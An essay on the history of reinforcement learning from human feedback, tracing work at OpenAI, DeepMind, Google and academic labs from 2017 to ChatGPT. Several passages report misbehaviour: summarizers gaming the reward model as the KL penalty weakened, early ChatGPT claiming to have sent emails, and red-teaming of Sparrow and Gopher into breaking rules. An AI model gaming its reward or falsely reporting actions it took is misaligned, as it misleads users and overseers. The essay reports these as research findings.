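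OpenAI took the KL penalty from this work. Natasha Jaques had used a version of it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory, and Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers. Without the penalty, one of the 2019 chatbots, which earned reward for asking questions, learned to ask one in every reply and to use the maximum number of words, in sentences like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible English and became more polite and cheerful. People rated them at about 14 to 15 points out of 35, compared with 11 to 12 for those trained without it. But Jaques and colleagues mention in a footnote that people rated the chatbots trained with it no higher than the model they had started from.

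The closest match to OpenAI's work came from Darmstadt in the same month. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, wanted to replace ROUGE, an automatic score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They found that people had rated as good only about 40% of the summaries ROUGE picked out as good. They trained a reward model on crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, collected for an earlier study, and used the model for reinforcement learning.

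Three people compared summaries of 20 articles from two versions of the same system. They rated the version trained on the learned reward higher 75% of the time, and the version trained on ROUGE higher 15% of the time. The test was tiny, but these researchers had learned a reward from human judgements, trained a summarizer on it with reinforcement learning, and produced summaries that people liked better. OpenAI's team had done no better on summaries by then.

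What the outside groups lacked was a strong model to train:

| Work | Published | Human judgements | What the training changed | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | May 2018 | Ratings of 800 translations | Recurrent translation model with a one-layer decoder of 1,024 units | Yes |
| Yi and colleagues | April 2019 | Yes-or-no answers on about 160,000 chatbot replies | Recurrent chatbot with one layer of 512 units | No |
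| Jaques and colleagues | July 2019 | Reactions inferred from 14,232 exchanges | Recurrent chatbot | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues | September 2019 | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | The part that picks sentences; the part that rewrites them stayed fixed | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | 5,000 choices per style task, up to 60,000 per summary task | All of a 774-million-parameter transformer | Yes |

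Amazon's group had more human judgements than OpenAI did, so a lack of labels was not the only obstacle. The Darmstadt group used Google's BERT, a large pretrained network, inside its reward model. It left BERT's weights unchanged, partly because adjusting them would have taken too much computing and partly because it had too few ratings. OpenAI's researchers had a language model that already wrote fluent text, and enough computing for the reward model to score two million of the language model's outputs per run. In their paper, they distinguished their work from the Darmstadt group's by its scale and wider range of tasks.

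These groups were only partly independent of OpenAI. The Heidelberg and MIT researchers both cite the 2017 paper, and the Heidelberg group used its formula. The Darmstadt researchers don't cite it. They connect their idea to work on inferring rewards from expert behavior, the Heidelberg group's translation research and their own earlier studies. So at least one group seems to have reached RLHF for text by another route.

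Without OpenAI, researchers would very likely still have developed RLHF for text by the end of 2019, as a way to make small summarizers and translators somewhat better. It is much less clear who would have tried it on a model with billions of parameters. Few organizations had such a model in 2020, and a university could not have trained one. A company that had one would have needed to spend a year making an unimpressive academic method work, as OpenAI's safety team did next.

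### The summaries that people preferred

Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In September 2020 it published a follow-up, which Christiano says was polished to the point where it "seemed to be production-ready". The follow-up, by Stiennon and colleagues, kept the method and one of the tasks but changed most of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's researchers stopped collecting labelers' choices during training and instead sent them large batches, retraining on everything collected so far. They also managed the labelers themselves, hiring them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They paid by the hour so that rushing wouldn't earn labelers more, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and fired the weakest labelers. Before seeing the original post, a labeler had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out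 ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Labelers were now comparing two summaries instead of four, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 38% from 2019.

The team dropped the news articles from training because copying an article's first three sentences beats the human-written summaries in that data set. Reddit posts are harder to summarize by copying. The model also started from supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, a variant that the 2019 team had tried and found to copy much less.

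The models were smaller relatives of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and the final data set had 64,832 comparisons. People compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which people like, but after a correction for length people still preferred them about 65% of the time. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

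For a company, the comparison between the small model and the large one mattered most, because a bigger model costs more to train and more each time a customer uses it. If human feedback could make a small model beat one ten times larger, it could pay for itself in a product, at least on this task.

The models also generalized beyond the Reddit posts they were trained on, about two-thirds of which were about relationships. The 6.7-billion-parameter model summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained specifically on news, and its summaries were much shorter. This suggested that the reward model had learned something general about good summaries.

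"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) gives the clearest early account of what happens when training pushes too hard against the reward model. The researchers weakened the KL penalty in steps and had people judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model's scores kept rising. In the most extreme runs, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. A competitor trying RLHF for the first time would probably have run into this problem, and could learn from the paper to expect it and which penalty setting had worked.

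Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or about $23,000 at the roughly three dollars per GPU-hour that cloud providers charged at the time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labor and a lot of the researchers' own time. Teaching an agent an Atari game in 2017 had cost about $60 in labor and computing, so the cost had risen at least several hundredfold, but it was still small for a company that could train a model like GPT-3.

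Stiennon and colleagues did not test whether labelers' thousands of hours comparing summaries would have been better spent writing good ones for a model to imitate, which they say they couldn't afford to do. The supervised models they beat had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, so part of the gain may have come from better human data rather than from reinforcement learning. Christiano himself has since written in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning "works nearly as well".

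### From a safety project to a product plan

OpenAI's team warned in its 2020 paper that the models could write offensive or biased summaries because they had learned from Reddit, and recommended a thorough study of the harms before releasing them to users. The team had shown only that the method could produce good summaries, not an assistant that follows any instruction. The description "production-ready," which dates from 2023, fits the training method better than the models. By 2020 the team knew how to manage labelers, how large the KL penalty should be, and how to keep reinforcement learning stable on a model with billions of parameters.

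The OpenAI researchers wrote that the same techniques would make it easier to train models that manipulate people or produce toxic text, and that better summarizing and similar skills could put people out of work. They didn't list helping other companies build commercial language models among the harms. They said the method would work for any task where people can compare outputs, such as dialogue and question answering. They also released their comparisons and hoped other machine learning researchers would take up the approach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a paper by translation researchers that appeared that November, already cites the OpenAI paper.

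OpenAI's lead over outsiders in this period was short. The team announced its main fix, collecting labels in batches, in the 2019 paper and published the result a year later. It must have had a working version before then, since the researchers tested over-optimization on an earlier version of their reward model, but the gap is unlikely to have been more than several months. Outsiders could also read about RLHF on language models for more than a year before they could buy a model trained with it, because the first InstructGPT models on sale had learned only from demonstrations.

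According to Christiano, the push toward products began on his own team after the 2020 paper, when some members started applying the results in production. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the paper, ended up leading a separate team that did this. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over the original team.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of the company, covers the same period from management's side. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, OpenAI's leaders took the success of GPT-3, which they had started selling in June 2020, as a sign that they should commercialize larger models. In 2021, according to the guide, they decided to use RLHF to improve the quality of their data. A study guide is weak evidence for an exact date, and this one doesn't cover the RLHF research before 2021. But the two accounts are consistent if Christiano's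 colleagues started the production work on their own initiative and management made it a priority some months later.

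## OpenAI's products: InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI offered customers the first InstructGPT model in January 2021, 13 or 14 months before Ouyang and colleagues posted their paper on 4 March 2022. OpenAI's own documents indicate that it didn't use reinforcement learning to train the models it sold in those months, so it doesn't appear to have sold RLHF models before publishing how it made them. The first model it sold that is known to be trained with reinforcement learning went on sale on 28 November 2022, almost nine months after the paper.

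The head start let OpenAI collect tens of thousands of requests from real customers, and its researchers based the paper's experiments on them.

### A beta that collected instructions

*OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) summarizes a talk for Scale AI in which Long Ouyang described how the project started. His team had studied human feedback purely as research for a while before GPT-3 went on sale. When OpenAI was about to launch its API, the interface through which developers pay to use its models, someone on the team suggested finding an easier way to interact with them. That puts the idea at about June 2020, a few months before the summarization paper, whereas Christiano remembers the push toward products coming after that paper. Both accounts can be right if the suggestion came first and the serious work later. Ouyang said the team put in much more effort once reinforcement learning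 showed "signs of life", but he gave no date.

The researchers needed instructions to train on, but GPT-3's customers seldom wrote any because the model didn't reliably follow them. So the researchers had labelers make up prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others were based on the uses people had described when they applied for access to the API. To keep the applicants anonymous, another labeler first turned their applications into general tasks.

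Labelers also wrote the answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues say in an appendix that OpenAI released this supervised model in beta in early 2021.

From then on, customers supplied the instructions. Whenever someone switched to an InstructGPT model in the Playground, the company's web page for trying out its models, OpenAI notified them that it could use their prompts to train later models. The researchers left out prompts that customers' own applications sent to the API, because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. They took at most about 200 prompts from each organization and removed personal information.

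The January 2021 method gave OpenAI no technical lead, because competitors already knew how to fine-tune a model on example answers. But they lacked a large group of customers typing requests into a model that tried to carry them out.

The beta was also public knowledge. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the API's waitlist and listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2021) described the models as specialized versions of GPT-3 that gave developers more control over the results. Rivals could have tried the models two months before OpenAI announced a training method.

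### What the researchers did with the prompts

For the experiments in the paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. The researchers kept the group small so they could stay in close contact with it.

Each stage of training had its own set of prompts:

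| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What people did with each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the outputs |

The first number counts some writing more than once, because labelers often wrote one instruction with several examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by choosing different sets of examples. Each ranking contains at least six pairwise comparisons, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 comparisons or more, at least three times as many as in the summarization work.

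Customers most often asked the model for open-ended writing, which made up 46% of the requests in the reward model's data. General questions made up 12% and brainstorming 11%. Summarization, the task on which OpenAI had shown in 2020 that RLHF worked well, made up 4%. A competitor who had read the 2020 paper would therefore still have had to guess how well RLHF worked on most of what customers wanted.

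The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters.

To make the comparison fairer, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and the team used the better one. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The test prompts also favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already improved on GPT-3, and people still dispute how much reinforcement learning added.

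The team also tried the main public alternative, FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Academic collections are full of classification and question answering, because a program can grade those, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. A competitor that relied on public data would have trained its model largely on tasks that were a small part of customer demand.

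InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there were many theories and offered several. The researchers suspected that it had seen few questions with false premises in training, and that it hedged too much because they had told labelers to reward humility. It also usually followed harmful instructions. When told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

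### The cost, and the fix for what the models forgot

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, and reinforcement learning took 60. Together they took about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from this that spending more on aligning existing models was then "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. They meant it as a lesson for alignment research, but any company with a large base model could read it as business advice. Ouyang gave the same advice in his 2022 talk, some months before ChatGPT came out.

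Reinforcement learning also did some damage. The models got worse at answering questions about a passage, at choosing a sensible ending for a story and at translating French into English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers wouldn't adopt a technique that made their models less capable. Their fix, mixing in ordinary text prediction, adds a second term to what the training maximizes:

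$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the penalized reward from the earlier recipe. The second measures how well the model predicts text sampled from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets that term's weight.

The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, which would have been simpler, but the reward dropped a lot and two of the question-answering scores never fully recovered. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty measures drift only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to control how the model handles a French sentence. Mixing in pretraining data improved the scores on every test, and the model beat GPT-3 on story endings. It stayed behind GPT-3 on translation and question answering, but labelers liked its outputs about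 as much as before.

This was useful for competitors to know, because anyone who applied the 2020 recipe to a general-purpose model would have run into the same losses and had to find a fix.

### Which training customers were paying for

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI sold in early 2022 differed from those described in its March paper. When OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in January, Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, relayed OpenAI's notice that customer feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive". By then OpenAI had moved from the first supervised version to FeedME, which it promised in a footnote to describe in a later publication. The March paper uses "InstructGPT" to mean a model trained with PPO, which customers could not yet buy.

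| Available from | Model | How OpenAI trained it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT models, in beta | Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by labelers |
| By 27 January 2022 | Updated InstructGPT models (text-davinci-001 and smaller ones), the API default | Fine-tuning on highly rated outputs (FeedME) |
| Later in 2022 | text-davinci-002, built on the newer GPT-3.5 base model | Fine-tuning on highly rated outputs (FeedME) |
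| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | RLHF with PPO, over several rounds |

OpenAI has since retired all the API models in this table. OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date.

So by January 2022 at the latest, OpenAI was selling models that had learned from human judgements of model outputs, by a method it hadn't published. The method was simple, though, and had a close precedent in the Amazon group's 2019 work. No document records when in 2021 OpenAI switched to it from the first version. RLHF may still have influenced the products through the outputs they imitated.

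It isn't clear why OpenAI held back the PPO models. FeedME may simply have been easier to repeat for each new model.

OpenAI had RLHF working for general instructions before it announced the results in January 2022. All the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage came from customers of the beta, so those training runs must have happened after January 2021. Earlier trials may have used prompts written by labelers. OpenAI's internal lead was therefore probably less than a year. The method had been public since 2019, so the lead was mostly in knowing that it worked on ordinary customers' requests.

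Customers noticed a difference with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO. In tests by Scale AI, its summaries were about 65% longer than those of text-davinci-002. When asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model. Labelers had already shown a preference for longer text in 2020.

### WebGPT

ChatGPT began with a project on answering questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model received a question and part of a web page as text, and replied with commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer using its quotes as references. Labelers could check the answer against the references instead of researching each question themselves.

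Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions as demonstrations for the model, and compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. People preferred the best model's answers to the labelers' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

That model was not trained with reinforcement learning. It learned to imitate the labelers, then wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. People preferred its answers to those of the plain imitation model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with PPO against the same kind of reward model. Combining the two approaches gave no significant further gain.

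In December 2021, OpenAI's researchers reported that a reward model could be more useful for choosing answers than for training. Choosing answers this way is expensive in a product, because the company has to generate 64 of them for every question a customer asks. Reinforcement learning takes more computing during training but no extra computing afterwards, and Nakano and colleagues did find it useful when little computing was available for each answer, as is the case for a free chatbot with many users.

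### The chat assistant

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on WebGPT and PPO, described ChatGPT's development in detail in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He had moved his team to language models after GPT-3. After WebGPT, it was clear to him that the next version should be conversational, because people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions.

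His team built the new assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. They soon found it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, but they put less emphasis on browsing as they saw how much the model already knew. Friends and family had access for a while, and the team was considering a public release.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and its first fine-tuned versions used the training pipeline of OpenAI's instruction-following models. Schulman called those models OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort because they were the ones going into production. That is hard to reconcile with the FeedME models that customers were getting at the time, unless reinforcement learning was producing models for internal use and outputs for FeedME to imitate. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were sometimes amazing and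 sometimes unhinged, and for a while people at OpenAI forgot about chat. The team later combined the instruction and chat data.

Schulman thought chat made the labelers' job much easier. It is hard to define a nice or helpful way to complete a text, but most people have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Labelers who agree on what they are looking for give the reward model more consistent preferences to learn.

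The ChatGPT announcement by OpenAI (2022) matches his account of the base model and the mixed data. Human trainers wrote the chat data by playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and added it. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI took trainers' conversations with the assistant, picked one of the assistant's messages at random, had the model write alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

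ChatGPT came from a different team than InstructGPT, which was the alignment team's project. Manke, who interviewed Schulman for the University of California, Berkeley, credits the reinforcement learning team that Schulman led. But at least ten of the InstructGPT paper's twenty authors appear in the ChatGPT acknowledgments, including Leike and Ouyang. Within OpenAI, know-how could spread through colleagues working together, an option most competitors did not have.

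OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and some accounts say it hurried the release after hearing of a chatbot at Anthropic. The release was so quiet that many employees didn't notice, according to a press account that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, even though the company had spent years on the method and months using the assistant. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors could have learned the commercial value of such a chatbot from the InstructGPT paper.

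Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman said. He thought outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but training once on answers written by people would not have been enough. They would have needed several rounds, with people correcting the model's own outputs each time, which is partway to reinforcement learning. He also thought text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, would have been fairly close if given a chat interface, although it was less accurate about its own limitations.

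Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a model suitable for a chatbot was in the API for about ten months and that he kept expecting someone else to build one with it. Developers have pointed out that OpenAI's rules prohibited most of the interesting chatbots for a long time. So the fact that nobody outside OpenAI released something like ChatGPT earlier is weak evidence that nobody else had thought of it or could have built it.

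### What OpenAI published and what it kept

The InstructGPT paper, published in March 2022, showed competitors the formulas, the size of each data set, how OpenAI chose and instructed its labelers, and how to fix the loss of abilities during training. It also included warnings, such as that reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable to train, which is why the researchers used 6 billion. The paper was a much better guide to training a general assistant than anything OpenAI had published before.

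OpenAI did not release the trained models, the customers' prompts, or the labelers' answers and rankings. The researchers published invented prompts that resembled the real ones to show what customers asked for, and they released samples of the models' outputs on public tests. The WebGPT team, whose questions came mostly from Reddit, did release a set of its comparisons.

For a lab with good engineers, the lack of real customer requests was a bigger obstacle than missing code would have been. Such a lab could hire 40 contractors, but it needed customers to collect 26,584 real requests for them to judge. It could have asked contractors to invent requests, as OpenAI did before its early product brought in real ones, but these would have been a worse match to what people wanted.

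OpenAI published much less about ChatGPT. The announcement describes the procedure in two paragraphs and omits the number of conversations and comparisons, the size of the model and all the training settings. Some of what the team learned was simple enough to state in a sentence. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber. In May 2024, a year and a half after the release, Schulman told Patel that the team had corrected this with roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and that the model then applied the lesson to abilities the examples didn't mention.

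## DeepMind and Google before 2023

OpenAI's best-placed rivals, DeepMind and Google, had the same owner. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 RLHF paper, and in March 2022 they published RLHF results on a language model larger than GPT-3. Two months earlier, Google researchers had described a chatbot that they trained on human ratings without reinforcement learning. When ChatGPT came out, Google had let the public try its chatbots only in limited demonstrations.

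### From Atari to a research agenda

DeepMind stayed with video games for another year after the 2017 paper. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents on demonstrations (recordings of good play) combined with people's choices between clips. DeepMind and OpenAI were still working together. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, was a coauthor, according to *Irving, Geoffrey*, ML Anthology's index of his publications.

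In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues put reinforcement learning from human feedback at the center of a research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The plan assumes that agents can learn people's intentions and that people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. For tasks too complex for people to judge alone, agents trained this way would help them evaluate the next agent.

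Leike and colleagues' safety agenda used commercial examples of tasks with no ready-made score to train on, including ordering food, answering emails, software engineering and running a business. They also wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than unaligned ones, so that nobody would have a reason to build the latter. OpenAI's researchers raised the same concern more than three years later, when they wrote about an alignment tax.

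DeepMind's safety researchers also cited Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiments, so ten months before OpenAI published its first RLHF results with GPT-2, they knew that someone had used RLHF on text.

### Irving's move

DeepMind got its expertise in language models partly by hiring Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on them. Irving was still presenting OpenAI's research on 24 April 2019, in *Safety at OpenAI*. He later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he left for DeepMind that year, so he moved in the last eight months of 2019. He had previously worked on theorem proving at Google Brain before leading OpenAI's Reflection Team, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

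In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan 2022), Irving said he had continued OpenAI's language work at DeepMind. He had co-written OpenAI's 2019 paper, so DeepMind could learn its contents directly from him.

He also knew things that are hard to learn from a paper. He told Filan that data quality improves with every extra round of working with the raters, that writing their instructions is a research task in itself, and that nobody should expect raters to absorb them at first glance. OpenAI's team had learned much the same from its failed summaries in 2019.

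### When DeepMind first had it working

DeepMind's first paper on RLHF for a language model came out in March 2022 and described GopherCite, a question-answering system. Several clues suggest that DeepMind had a working version of the method well before then.

A month earlier, DeepMind had published a paper on using one language model to elicit bad behavior from another. Irving told Filan that his team trained the attacking model with code it had built for other papers and hardly had to change. In those papers, the reward came from a network that mimics human judgement. So DeepMind already had working RLHF code when it ran the attack experiments.

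The GopherCite paper also mentions that WebGPT and Google's LaMDA came out while the system was being developed. WebGPT came out in December 2021, so the project was under way by then. The researchers went through six rounds of rating and retraining, each of which needed thousands of new human judgements. If each round took one to two months and the last ended in February 2022, they trained the first model with reinforcement learning between April and September 2021. The length of a round is a guess, but much shorter rounds would be hard to manage.

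The project can't have started before the team had its base model, Gopher, which Irving said in July 2022 he had been playing with for one or two years. DeepMind may have tried the method on smaller models before it had Gopher. Irving mentions doing more summarization work after he left OpenAI, but doesn't say whether it involved reinforcement learning.

Based on these dates, DeepMind had the method working on a large language model for six to eleven months before publishing. OpenAI probably also had InstructGPT working for less than a year before publishing, and the two labs may have gotten the method working within months of each other.

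### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system built on the 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher. GopherCite sends a question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer supported by a word-for-word quote. As with WebGPT, the quote makes the answer easier to check. Irving wanted checkable answers for debate, which has to end in facts that a judge can verify.

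OpenAI had paid people to write example answers. DeepMind's researchers instead prompted Gopher with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers. Contractors rated them, and the researchers kept about 5,000 good ones for supervised fine-tuning. This is OpenAI's FeedME method, which DeepMind used as a first step toward RLHF.

Raters then chose between pairs of answers. They also marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and supported, meaning that the quote was enough to show the answer was true. The researchers accepted only raters whose choices matched the researchers' own at least 85% of the time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it for reinforcement learning with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an older relative of PPO, and a KL penalty. They ran the whole cycle four times on short-answer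 questions and twice more on questions that need an explanation.

Menick and colleagues state that their approach follows the 2017 paper and OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020, and that other researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for over a decade. The citations can't show how much DeepMind learned from reading the earlier papers, because Irving was an author of both the 2019 paper and Menick's.

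Raters judged 80% of the best model's answers to short factual questions to be both plausible and supported. For questions from the Reddit forum that WebGPT had also used, the figure was 67%. The two numbers come from different kinds of model:

| Questions | Model | First answer it wrote | Best of many, picked by the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual | Supervised fine-tuning only | 50% | 80% (of 64) |
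| Short factual | With reinforcement learning | 61% | 75% (of 64) |
| Explanations | Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 58% (of 64) |
| Explanations | With reinforcement learning | 46% | 67% (of 16) |

The model that scored 80% was trained without reinforcement learning. When the system wrote a single answer, reinforcement learning added about ten points. Using the reward model to pick the best of many answers added more, and reinforcement learning then helped on only one of the two sets of questions. Each figure rests on about 120 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the gap between 80% and 75% is within the margin of error. But WebGPT had reported nearly the same result. Anyone at Google who read both papers could reasonably conclude that the reward model was the valuable part and that reinforcement learning was optional.

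The reward model's scores could also determine when GopherCite declined to answer. When it answered "I don't know" to the roughly 30% of questions where its best answer scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on one question set and from 67% to 80% on another.

The scores don't measure truth, because a quote can support a false answer if the page is wrong or describes a fictional world. The training did not improve results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

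### Sparrow

In September 2022, DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. It was built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that was a quarter of Gopher's size but stronger. Like GopherCite, Sparrow could search the web and show its evidence.

DeepMind's new idea for Sparrow was to divide good behavior into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". The researchers collected two kinds of data. For the first, raters picked the best of several replies. For the second, a person tried to talk Sparrow into breaking a given rule and then reported whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of data. The first model predicts which reply people will prefer, and the second estimates the chance that Sparrow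 broke a given rule in a conversation.

If a rater rejects a reply that is both dull and insulting, a single preference score doesn't show which fault mattered. Asking the rater whether the reply breaks one specific rule removes the ambiguity, and researchers can add a rule by writing a sentence and collecting examples of it. Some of the rules prohibited claiming to have a body or to take actions in the real world, the same kind of fault that Schulman's team at OpenAI was correcting in ChatGPT.

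To choose a reply, Sparrow wrote eight candidates, four with evidence from a search and four without, and picked the one with the highest combined score:

$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+e^{\bar p}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar p$ is the average preference score, and $f_i$ is the estimated chance that the reply follows rule $i$. Suppose there are 23 rules. Reply A's preference score is one point above average, so the first factor is 0.73. It has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but only a 10% chance of following the last. The second factor, the geometric mean of these chances, is 0.90, and the combined score is 0.66. Reply B has an average preference score and a 99% chance of following each rule, so its combined score is 0.50. The formula picks A even though A probably breaks a rule, because averaging over 23 rules dilutes a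 single violation. The reward in reinforcement learning also averages over the rules, though it scales the preference and rule parts differently.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded 8% of the time, less often than with a Chinchilla chatbot guided only by a written prompt. When Sparrow gave evidence for its answer to a factual question, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Training on preferences alone made the replies more popular but also made them break more rules, so the rule model was necessary.

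Sparrow's makers wrote that its rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". The training didn't help with stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. They suspected that this was partly because they had collected less data on some sensitive rules, to spare the raters. Irving said in August 2026, on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that Sparrow was fairly good at not saying racist things when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, he said, it would readily write racist poems.

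Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-authored the paper, which described a chatbot trained with RLHF and came out two months before ChatGPT.

### Models that stayed inside

DeepMind developed GopherCite in six rounds, so it had trained at least five earlier versions with RLHF before the ones it reported. Those earlier versions wrote many of the answers that raters judged in the next round. Glaese and colleagues also trained Sparrow partly on the output of its own earlier versions. A paper about RLHF on a language model therefore usually describes the last models in a long series that the lab used internally, and it can be published most of a year after the first of them was trained.

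DeepMind used these models internally only in a narrow sense, to produce training data and experimental results. Neither paper describes staff using them for daily work, as OpenAI's staff did with early versions of ChatGPT. Irving told Filan that DeepMind had also built "bits and pieces" of a debate system "but not in a form that we've shared so far". There is no sign that the group also kept a better RLHF method unpublished.

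### LaMDA

Google's own researchers took a different approach. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) described a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters. Google had first shown LaMDA publicly in May 2021, so the project was older than WebGPT.

Crowd workers held thousands of conversations with LaMDA. Five other workers then marked each reply "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. In a separate set of 8,000 conversations, some with people trying to provoke the model, three workers marked whether each reply broke any of Google's safety objectives. These are absolute ratings, since workers didn't compare replies with each other.

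The researchers trained LaMDA to predict the ratings as well as to write replies. In use, it writes several candidates, discards any with a low predicted safety rating, and ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

LaMDA ranked its candidate replies by adding three times the predicted chance that a reply was sensible to the chances that it was specific and interesting. A reply with chances of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 would score 3.1, while one with chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 would score 3.6 and be chosen, despite being less likely to make sense. The researchers also used these predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of conversation from the original training data, then trained LaMDA to imitate the best 800,000.

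Google already had most of the parts of RLHF. It had collected large numbers of human judgements of a model's outputs and trained a network on them to score outputs. It used the scores to choose between replies and to select text for the model to imitate. It did not have the model write new replies and train it directly on their scores. Amazon's Alexa group had stopped at about the same point in 2019.

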